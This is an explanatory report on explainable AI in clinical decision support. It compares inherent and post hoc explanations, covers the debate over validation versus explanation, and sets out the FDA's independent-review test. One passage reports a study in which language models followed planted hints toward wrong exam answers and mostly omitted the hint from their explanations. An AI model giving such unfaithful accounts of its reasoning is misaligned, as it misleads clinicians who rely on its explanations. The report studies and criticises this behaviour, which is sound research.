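# Explainable AI in clinical decision support: inherent and post hoc explanations, and when each applies

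## The two forms of explanation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a risk, a likely diagnosis or a draft report. Explainable AI is the set of methods for showing people why such software produced a given output. Some models are simple enough that a person can find the reason by examining the model itself, which is called an inherent explanation. Other models are too complex for this, so a separate method has to explain the output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation.

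MYCIN, a 1970s program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, reached its conclusions through logical steps over symbols that a person could read. It could therefore print a trace of those steps. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) describes such traces as the basis for explanation in early AI. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. Later statistical models handled uncertain, messy data better, but many of them leave no trace that a doctor could understand.

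### Three examples

The simplest example used below is a hypothetical blood-test risk score for patients arriving in an emergency department. It multiplies the patient's age and five laboratory results each by its own fixed weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability of death within thirty days. These six pieces of information are the score's input features, and a clinician knows what each one means.

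A chest X-ray classifier labels an image, for example as "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung). Its input features are pixels. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has just over a million of them, and no single pixel means anything on its own. A neural network computes the label from the pixels through a long chain of simple arithmetic, using millions of weights that a training program has adjusted on past images. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested automatic flagging of pneumothorax on 97,651 radiographs and found that it was fast and highly accurate at identifying the cases that needed treatment.

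A language model that drafts reports is a generative model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, whereas a classifier produces a single label. In the study by Huang and colleagues, radiologists worked from such drafts on 11,980 radiographs during live care. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient with the drafts, and radiologists who rated the reports saw no change in accuracy or text quality.

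AI products that draft radiology reports are now approaching the US market. The Food and Drug Administration has given at least two of them its breakthrough designation, which speeds up the review of a device but does not clear it for sale. One is Aidoc's First Read, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Another is from Harrison.ai, which announced the designation in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The drafts still contain errors, as do reports by people. In one large chest X-ray study covered by a 2026 systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Someone therefore has to decide which sentences of a draft to believe, and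 a draft with no explanation attached doesn't help them do so.

### Inherent and post hoc

Some models have an inherent explanation, which is built in, and others get a post hoc explanation, which is produced afterwards. Holzinger and colleagues applied this division to medicine in 2019. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) bases the distinction on the complexity of the data and the model. Explainability is inherent when a model has few inputs, the inputs mean something to a clinician, and someone can state how they relate to the output, as with the blood-test score. When the data and the model are too complex for that, as with the X-ray classifier and the report-drafting model, any explanation has to be post hoc.

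In this report, an inherently explainable model is one whose own formula or rules a person can read and follow from input to output. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, describe such procedures as reverse engineering from a record of inputs and outputs. That description fits the methods that work on any model, which change an input, measure how the output changes, and infer what mattered. Other methods need access to the inside of the network, including many that produce heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that most influenced the output.

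A black box is a model that people cannot follow from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds: functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret. A secret function can still be simple. If a vendor sold the blood-test score without publishing its weights, the score would be a black box to the hospital, even though anyone with the weights could calculate it by hand.

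Researchers use different terms for the two forms. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" if people can read it and "explainable" if it is a black box with a second model attached to explain it. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for cardiologists, makes the same distinction. Holzinger and colleagues write "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of brain imaging research, reports that neither word has a formal definition in AI.

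Rudin objects to calling an approximation of a black box an "explanation", because readers will assume it describes the model's actual calculation. She prefers "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Her worry is sound, but the medical literature has settled on the broader use, so "explainable" here covers both forms, with "inherently" or "post hoc" marking the difference. "Interpretable model" usually means the inherent kind.

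### Local and global

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. For the blood-test score, the global explanation is the list of weights, and a local explanation might be that Mrs Jones's result is high mainly because of her kidney function.

Post hoc methods can also be local or global. Hatherley and colleagues give SHAP as an example of a local method. It divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the input features. Their global example is the partial dependence plot, a curve showing how predictions change with one feature across the whole dataset. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) points out that an account of how a model treats, say, patients over eighty could count as either.

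*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review of what makes health professionals accept medical AI, found that they cared most about local explanation. They wanted to know which features counted for this patient, how certain the output was, and what similar cases looked like. Researchers dispute whether current post hoc methods can provide this. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, report the view of Ghassemi and colleagues that no reliable computation can tell whether an explanation is specific to the patient or reflects how the model operates in general. A doctor may read "previous self-harm" beside a suicide-risk score as the reason this patient scored high, when it is closer to a fact about patients overall.

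### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it seems sensible to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping the two apart, since an explanation can have either property without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it leads people to believe something untrue about the model.

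Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial language models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a hint naming a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%. Accuracy was 65 to 74 percentage points lower than on the same questions without a hint, so the hint clearly changed most of the answers. Yet ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in only about half the cases. A clinician reading the other explanations would have seen a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign that a hint had influenced the answer.

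These results come from 2025 models and a small set of questions, and the automatic search for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones. Being trained to follow instructions may justify the models' use of the hint, but it doesn't justify leaving the hint out of their explanations when it changed the answer.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to the model. Rudin illustrates this with software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose the software uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would explain them by a feature the software doesn't use. Similarly, an explanation based on age could closely match a medical risk score that uses kidney function but not age.

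Asking clinicians whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was correct would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead experiment on the model, for instance by deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking that the output changes.

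An explanation can also be faithful to the model but implausible to a doctor. McCradden and colleagues mention a heat map for a pneumothorax diagnosis that highlights the patient's shoulder, which any doctor would spot as an error. The map may be wrong about how the classifier reached its diagnosis. Or the map may be right, and the classifier used something near the shoulder that has nothing to do with the lung, in which case the map has exposed a dangerous model. A doctor can't tell which from the heat map alone.

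A post hoc explanation can be incomplete without being false. Some critics argue that such explanations are unfaithful by definition. Rudin's version of the argument is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, but this shows only that an explanation shorter than the model must leave something out. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. "With a lactate of 2 instead of 4, this patient would have fallen below the alarm threshold" comes from a separate procedure after training, yet it is true of the model if running the model on the altered input gives that result. It is also very partial, as Sokol and Vogt (2023) note in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, and tells us little about the next patient. Jacovi and Goldberg expect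 that no method will be strictly faithful everywhere, and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is and on which inputs. For someone choosing a tool, that seems a more useful standard than complete faithfulness.

### A difference of degree

A regression or decision tree can be too large for a person to understand, even though these types of model are often considered readable and neural networks are not. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("Is lactate above 4?"), each answer leading to another question until the patient reaches an endpoint with a prediction. If each patient's path has twelve questions, the tree can have 4,095 questions and 4,096 endpoints. A clinician could inspect any of them, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind or tell by reading it whether it handles patients with diabetes sensibly.

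In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes decomposable models from simulatable ones. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and simulatable if a person could grasp the whole model and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. A decision tree can be decomposable, because every question in it makes sense, but too large to be simulatable. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and points out that a sufficiently large one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

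Even when a tree is too large to understand as a whole, the explanation for one patient remains short and exact, because that patient's route through the tree is still only twelve questions long. Sokol and Vogt build on this, noting that an algorithm can extract a brief rule or a counterfactual from the branches of a huge tree. By the definitions above, that is a post hoc explanation of a transparent model, and it is guaranteed to be truthful because its content comes from the tree itself. They suggest asking where an explanation gets its information. An explanation drawn from the model's own structure is more reliable than one drawn from a second, approximate model, whether it is called inherent or post hoc.

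Researchers disagree about which models count as transparent. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data*, a review of work on genetic and other molecular data, classes gradient boosting as transparent, although the method typically adds together the outputs of hundreds of small trees. The review also found that 78.3% of the gradient boosting work used feature relevance scores, which a transparent model should not need. Hatherley and colleagues class random forests, which also combine many trees, as black boxes. Some claims of built-in explanation have also not held up under testing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, the weights that certain language networks assign to different words of the input. Researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

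Even a small, fully visible model can mislead the person looking at it. Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, which also depends heavily on the reader's background knowledge. A formula that is obvious to the engineer who built it may mean nothing to clinicians on a ward, and a short formula whose inputs come from a neural network means little to anybody. They cite an experiment in which people looked at a drawing of a decision tree and had to name its most important feature. People tended to pick the feature in the top box because it comes first, but that feature is not necessarily the most important.

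## Whether a clinical model needs an explanation, and who needs it

Not everyone who deals with a clinical model needs an explanation of it, and an explanation that helps one person may be useless to another. So the first decision, before choosing a method, is whether an explanation would help somebody do something. Researchers disagree about how often it would. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers, published over six years in 25 journals, that argue for or against requiring explanations. They found no consensus and no trend towards either side.

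### Who asks, and for what

Developers mostly want explanations that help them find faults. A team building the X-ray classifier needs to know whether it has picked up a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. A label that appears mainly on films from one ward could be a shortcut. If an explanation highlights the label, the team can cover it, run the image again and see whether the output changes. A misleading explanation wastes only a few hours of their time. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, cites evidence that explanations often serve only for this kind of internal troubleshooting and never reach users.

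Clinicians usually want to check one case. Suppose the blood-test score gives a patient a 30% risk of death, but the patient looks well. If the doctor can see that a very high potassium result accounts for most of the risk, she can consider whether blood cells burst in the sample tube, which raises the reading, and repeat the test. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring list three needs: to resolve such disagreements, to have grounds for accepting an output, and to notice when bias or a spurious pattern has affected it.

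A doctor also has to combine the output with facts that the model never received. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, a proprietary American score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that themselves, and many may not know that they need to. Similarly, a doctor who can read the blood-test score knows that it includes age but not frailty, so she can treat a frail patient's risk as higher than the score. With a black box, she can't tell whether the model has already accounted for frailty, so she might count it twice.

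Patients may want to understand, and sometimes contest, decisions about their care. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, discusses a proposed right to contest AI diagnoses, which would entitle patients to information about the data, the risk of bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. Little of this information concerns how the model calculates its output. Gerdes doubts that most patients could use so much information while also taking in a diagnosis. It is also unclear what patients want. In a Danish survey that Gerdes cites, people most wanted physicians to remain responsible for treatment, followed by explainability and then testing for discrimination. But a citizens' jury study found that people were less inclined to put explainability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

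Hospitals and regulators are responsible for many patients. A hospital needs to know whether a model works on its own patients and whether it will still work after the hospital changes scanners. A regulator needs to know whether a product is safe and effective. They can answer most of these questions with performance data, though *Clinical deployment environments*, a paper on putting medical AI into service, argues that explanations can also help hospitals manage risk and auditors check systems. Anyone who allocates a scarce treatment needs a rule that they can state and defend before they know who will lose out.

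### The case for relying on validation

The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from the philosopher Alex John London. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets it out before disagreeing with it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why, and that the same should go for software. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance of a compensating benefit.

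Medical history gives this argument some support, because plausible explanations have harmed patients. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Many women would have had smaller operations if surgeons had asked for outcome data earlier and relied less on the explanation.

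On this view a hospital should rely on validation, which means measuring a model's performance on patients outside its training data. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a theory of why that is enough to justify believing an output. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Their example is a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a particular dose because the system is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

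- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how the developers built the model
- its record of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post hoc explanation doesn't solve the problem it is meant to solve. If a second program produces a heat map for a skin cancer classifier, the doctor has to trust that the map represents the classifier's workings, and she has no more insight into the second program than into the first. This is a good objection to taking explanations on faith. But if reliability can justify belief in a black box, it can also justify belief in an explanation program that has been tested and found reliable. Durán and Jongsma allow for this. Although they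 present their theory as one that doesn't require transparency, they later describe transparency as a further sign of reliability, and even as necessary for establishing it.

Their theory covers what to believe, but not what to do. They imagine an algorithm that reliably detects when a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and some of these babies will never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction. Explaining how the algorithm reached it wouldn't settle their disagreement, which depends on how they weigh undertreatment against overtreatment.

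### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

One of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed objects that a black box that recommends treatments does not give the reason for choosing a treatment for a particular patient. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium has such a reason, even though nobody fully understands what lithium does in the brain. She can name the factors behind her decision, and can decide against lithium if the patient is very unlike the people in the trials. The objection has less force against a black box that only reports a finding, such as a pneumothorax, because the doctor still makes the treatment decision for reasons she can give.

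Evidence about a model may also apply less well to new settings than evidence about a drug. Another paper in the same review describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a Thai hospital with poor lighting, it could not grade many of the photographs because their quality was too low. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A claim that a model is validated therefore always needs to specify where and in which patients it was tested, and an explanation does not replace that testing.

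The drug comparison also assumes that AI products go through something like a drug trial. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), who are sympathetic to the comparison, report in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that most AI devices then on the US market had not been through one. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared them as substantially equivalent to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusts an approved drug relies on trial evidence that other people have examined, but many of these devices had no such evidence.

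In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison more broadly. Medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Anyone can take an aspirin, but only trained staff may operate an X-ray machine, because they need to know how it can go wrong. Cinà and colleagues think AI is more like the X-ray machine, since it can disadvantage particular groups, become less reliable when its input data change, and depend on spurious correlations. They also argue that medicine should find out why unexplained drugs work, rather than treat doctors' tolerance of them as a standard to aim for.

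Defenders of explanation also argue that a hospital can both test a model and explain it, and that explanations can make testing cheaper. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those whom doctors treat in practice. If an explanation shows that a model depends on something clinically absurd, developers can drop the model before anyone pays for a trial. This argument seems right, and most defenders of validation could accept it, because the developers use the explanation and doctors don't have to do anything with it.

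### The case against post hoc explanations

Babic and colleagues go further than London. They think post hoc explanations can leave a doctor worse off than no explanation. They mainly criticize surrogates, which are simple models fitted to the outputs of a black box and then presented as accounts of it. The surrogate's reasons may not be the black box's reasons, so the doctor gains what they call "ersatz understanding", a false sense that she understands the system better.

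Several practical problems follow. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and even an expert may be unable to say why. After a mistake, an investigator may have to piece together partial, approximate explanations of several connected black boxes, which can obscure the cause. Doctors may also combine an explanation with what they already believe and find the result more convincing than they should. If regulators required explanations, developers might avoid any model that a simple surrogate can't imitate, even when it is the most accurate. Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use explanations to generate hypotheses and then test them.

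Ghassemi and colleagues similarly distinguish decisions about one patient from checks on a whole system. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or protection from bias to decisions about individual patients. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, adds that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor these systems for flaws and biases.

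An explanation method that is too unreliable for one patient can still be good enough for an audit. A doctor at the bedside has a single heat map and little time to check it before making a decision. An auditor might look at 1,000 maps and find that 300 highlight the corner where the ward label sits. Any one map could be wrong, but the pattern is worth investigating, and the auditor can cover the labels and run the images again.

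Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations often failed to reveal spurious correlations, so an audit that finds nothing suspicious in the heat maps doesn't show that the model is free of shortcuts. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that many of these methods may add uncertainty without resolving the original uncertainty.

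### Rudin's dilemma

Even a very good surrogate presents a dilemma. A completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, as Rudin points out, but an explanation that doesn't match the black box completely is wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and since nobody knows for certain which explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanation or the black box.

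The first half of the dilemma is good advice. If a one-page rule list reproduces a neural network's outputs, the hospital should use the rule list. The second half combines two different complaints, that an explanation is false and that it is incomplete.

The complaint that a surrogate's explanations are false is often fair, but the 90% agreement figure doesn't capture the problem well. Among 1,000 patients, the surrogate and the black box disagree about 100. The hospital can identify those patients by running both models, and it could withhold their explanations. The explanations for the other 900 are more worrying, because the two models give the same answer, possibly from different features. In Rudin's example, a surrogate uses race to imitate a model based on age and criminal history. No rate of agreement would rule out this problem.

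Other explanations aren't meant to imitate the model. The statement "This score takes no account of frailty" leaves out nearly everything about how the score works, but it can be entirely true, and a doctor can act on it. Rudin wants judges to have the same kind of fact about COMPAS. So the dilemma shows that an explanation is false only when somebody presents it as the model's own calculation and it isn't.

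An incomplete explanation can still be useless if it leaves out what the user needed. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Even if both maps correctly show which part of the picture mattered, a user can't learn from either one why the network would choose one label over the other.

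The alternative that Babic and colleagues recommend supports this reading. They suggest letting users request outputs for different versions of the input. They compare this to a decision aid that doctors and parents can use together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating a baby born at the limits of viability. Each output would be a counterfactual explanation, like the earlier lactate example, and would involve no surrogate. Babic and colleagues don't object to learning about a black box from the outside, only to replacing it with a simpler model and forgetting that the two may differ.

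### What a partial explanation can do

Cinà and colleagues reply to seven criticisms of explainable AI. Besides the drug comparison and the claim that trials make explanations unnecessary, the critics say that explanations can be wrong, that users misread them, that no objective measure of a good explanation exists, that they fail for individual patients, and that they don't suit every user. Cinà and colleagues concede much of this, but generally answer that these are reasons to improve the methods and train the users. Researchers often misinterpret p-values, for example, and nobody concludes that science should give up significance testing. This answer is weaker than it looks because a p-value has an exact definition, which a teacher can use to correct a student's misreading, while many explanations, as Cinà and colleagues accept, have no agreed standard to check a reading against.

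Their reply about individual patients is stronger. They point out that Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to images. Pixels have no meaning of their own, so a doctor has to interpret them. When a heat map highlights the area around a kidney, she sees a kidney, but she can't tell whether the network responded to it or to some texture there. Health records, by contrast, contain variables she already understands. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, she can consider whether it makes sense for them to matter. She also has a reason to distrust a prediction when its explanation treats a laboratory result she finds alarming as harmless.

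When an explanation attributes a prediction to glucose, the doctor knows what "glucose" means, but the attribution may still be wrong. Naming a sensible feature makes an explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model works. Attributions are easier to test with record data than with images. Someone can change the glucose value, leave everything else alone and run the model again, and the altered patient is usually one who could exist. In an image, changing a single pixel reveals little, and blanking out a whole kidney creates an image unlike any in the training data.

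Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend post hoc explanations on different grounds. They accept that these explanations don't reproduce a black box's calculation, but argue that users can still gain functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how a system's output will change when its input changes. Most drivers understand a car's brakes in this sense. They know that they need more distance to stop on a wet road, even though they can't describe the hydraulics. Science also relies on idealised models that are literally false but still help people understand things. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite one experiment in which post hoc explanations improved people's ability to predict a model's responses to new inputs, and another in which highlighted images made radiologists more accurate at finding lung lesions.

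Critics and defenders can both measure functional understanding. A doctor who has seen ten explanations has learned something real about the model if she can predict what it will do with an eleventh patient, but if she only feels more confident, her understanding is ersatz. She may also predict well for ordinary patients and badly for unusual ones, for whom she most needs to know when the model will fail. A test should therefore include some unusual patients.

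The same paper argues that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgement, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfectly faithful explanations. But a doctor can question a colleague, give her new information and hold her responsible for the answer, and most explanation software allows none of this.

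A doctor who needs to justify relying on a model can often do so with information about the system as a whole. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring describe "institutional explanations", which cover who built the system, how the developers tried to avoid bias and whether they worked with its intended users. They suggest combining these with post hoc explanations and with facts about reliability, training data and known weak points. For example, a doctor deciding whether to trust a classifier may find it more useful to know that it misses one pneumothorax in twenty at her hospital than to see a heat map.

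### When a less accurate model may be better

London's argument assumes that a more accurate model leads to better care. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that patients benefit only if clinicians use the output well, and that clinicians may use a readable model better. Experts in a task often reject an algorithm's advice, even after watching it perform well, and especially when they find the algorithm opaque. Accuracy also matters less for some uses. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted a tool only to draw their attention to suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves.

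A readable model that detects fewer cases than a black box could still lead to more patients being treated if staff act on more of its alerts. Suppose staff would otherwise miss 100 patients with sepsis, and a black box flags 90 of them while a readable model flags 80. If staff act on half of the black box's alerts, 45 patients get treatment. The readable model does better if staff act on more than about 56% of its alerts. At 70%, 56 patients get treatment. This calculation leaves out false alarms, and an explanation that persuades staff to follow correct alerts may also persuade them to follow wrong ones.

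*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a model in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and gives no reasons for its alerts. On recorded calls, it identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. They seem to have largely ignored the alerts.

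Nobody has established why the dispatchers were cautious about the model's alerts. Hildt reports that Julia Amann and colleagues suggested explanations could increase trust and compliance, but the cause may have been poor training or the model's many false alerts. The dispatchers' caution was partly reasonable if the cause was false alerts, since each one risks sending an ambulance that another patient needs. The trial shows that better accuracy on recordings doesn't always improve care, but it doesn't show that an explanation would have helped.

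Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with London less than they seem to. London objects to giving up accuracy for a simpler model when nobody has shown a benefit that makes up for the loss. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe what that benefit might be, but they don't claim to have shown it for any particular product, and they don't want to ban black boxes. Both positions imply that a hospital should compare what happens to patients when staff use each model. Rudin disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, especially on structured records, so hospitals may have to choose between accuracy and readability less often than London supposes.

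### Arrhythmia and dialysis

Some of the disagreement goes away once people specify how a model will be used. Blackman and Veerapen found that many arguments for requiring explanations assume that an unexplained tool makes the decision by itself, or that the doctor has no other information. They consider the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but don't think it extends to every unexplained tool that advises a doctor. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024), bioethicist Melissa McCradden makes the related point that doctors will need to combine several sources of evidence for the foreseeable future, and should ask what the AI output adds to the rest.

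Hildt also rejects a single rule for all systems, and quotes Amann and colleagues on the "considerable uncertainty" about how useful explanations will be. Gerdes emphasises the stakes in each case. A black-box system at a Copenhagen hospital scores knee arthritis to help prioritise patients referred for an MRI scan. Little harm is likely, so a lack of explanation may be acceptable. The stakes are much higher for an imagined system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. Without some account of why it ranked surgery first, the doctor can't discuss the options properly and the patient can't give informed consent.

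Whether a model needs an explanation can't depend only on the stakes, because Babic and colleagues accept a black box for a task where mistakes can kill. Their example is RhythmAnalytics, a neural network that detects more than 15 types of abnormal heart rhythm, or arrhythmia, from electrocardiograms. Because an arrhythmia is a fact about the patient, cardiologists can label a large set of recordings, compare the network's answers with theirs and count the errors for each type of rhythm. In a doubtful case, a cardiologist can look at the recording herself. If the black box makes fewer errors than a readable model on similar patients, a doctor gains little from being able to follow its calculation, and her patients get less accurate results if she insists on the readable model. Developers may still want explanations to find out why the network fails on certain recordings.

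For contrast, Babic and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the extent of patients' kidney damage in order to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. If there are ten machines for fourteen patients, the four who miss out, or their families, will ask why. Telling them that the model is 95% accurate doesn't answer their question, because even a perfect measurement of kidney damage leaves open whether the machines should go to the sickest patients, those likely to gain the most, or those who have waited longest. Someone has to choose the criterion, and the people affected have a claim to know what it is and to see that it applied to everyone.

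A post hoc explanation wouldn't give them that. It might attribute the refusal of one patient to his age and of another to her blood results, when the system may have applied a different rule. Babic and colleagues conclude that the hospital should use an inherently explainable model whose criteria it fixes in advance, and that it may be right to give up some accuracy for a fair procedure. The public can then argue about the criteria before anyone falls ill, and a patient can point out the mistake if the hospital enters the wrong creatinine result.

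The hospital could try to split the task, using a black box to estimate kidney damage and a published rule to allocate the machines. This would make the choice of values visible and let the hospital test the estimate like any other measurement. But if the black box underestimated damage in one group of patients, a rule favouring the sickest would pass them over while appearing fair. The hospital would have to check the estimate's errors separately for each group, and patients would still need a way to challenge their own estimates, such as a second measurement by another method.

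## What the law requires to be explained

None of the American and European rules covered here requires a developer to use an inherently explainable model or to supply a post hoc explanation. They mostly call for documentation of what the software is for, what data went into it and how well it performs. An American test for decision support also calls for reasons that a clinician can check for an individual patient.

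### The independent-review test in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. Congress created an exemption for some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
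- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that doesn't meet a condition can still be sold, but as a device under FDA oversight. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption.

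The FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a correction issued on 29 January, which the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, so a developer may take a different approach if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation.

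To meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that a developer explain the following in plain language:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how to obtain them
- the general method, the data behind it and the results of the studies that validated it
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

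This advice applies regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary. The guidance lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so a black-box model isn't automatically excluded. Vendors also don't have to publish their models' weights.

Most of this information is about data and performance, but an example in the guidance shows that this isn't enough. A hypothetical product reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its overall performance. The product still fails because clinicians can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which key variables influenced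 the recommendation.

Two other examples show how specific the reasons have to be. Both products rank treatments by searching clinical studies for patients similar to the one being treated, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer product passes because it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and gives the basis for its ranking. The depression product lists its inputs but fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. A doctor using the cancer product can open the best-matching study and decide whether her patient resembles the people in it, without knowing the search algorithm's calculations.

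A readable model would therefore not be enough on its own, because a list of weights doesn't show how the model was validated or whether the patient's record was complete. Documentation that described only the system as a whole would not be enough either. A post hoc attribution could supply the key variables for each patient, since the guidance sets no method for finding them. But the law requires the basis of the recommendation, which an unfaithful attribution doesn't give. The guidance suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but this wouldn't reveal that an attribution was unfaithful.

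The clinician also needs time for her review. People tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions (automation bias), and the FDA considers this worse in urgent situations. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the independent-review condition, however good the explanation is. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device even if it uses only ordinary information from the patient's record.

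### Applying the test to the three examples

The blood-test score's inputs all count as medical information, so whether the FDA would regulate it depends mainly on how doctors use it. In the examples that Innolitics transcribed, the FDA does not focus its oversight on software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant to help with planning, but it does focus on software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. A thirty-day risk of death falls between the two. If emergency staff used the score to decide whom to treat in the next few minutes, the FDA would probably regard it as a device, even though a doctor could check the calculation by hand. The developer would have a better case for avoiding regulation if doctors used the score later, to plan follow-up after discharge.

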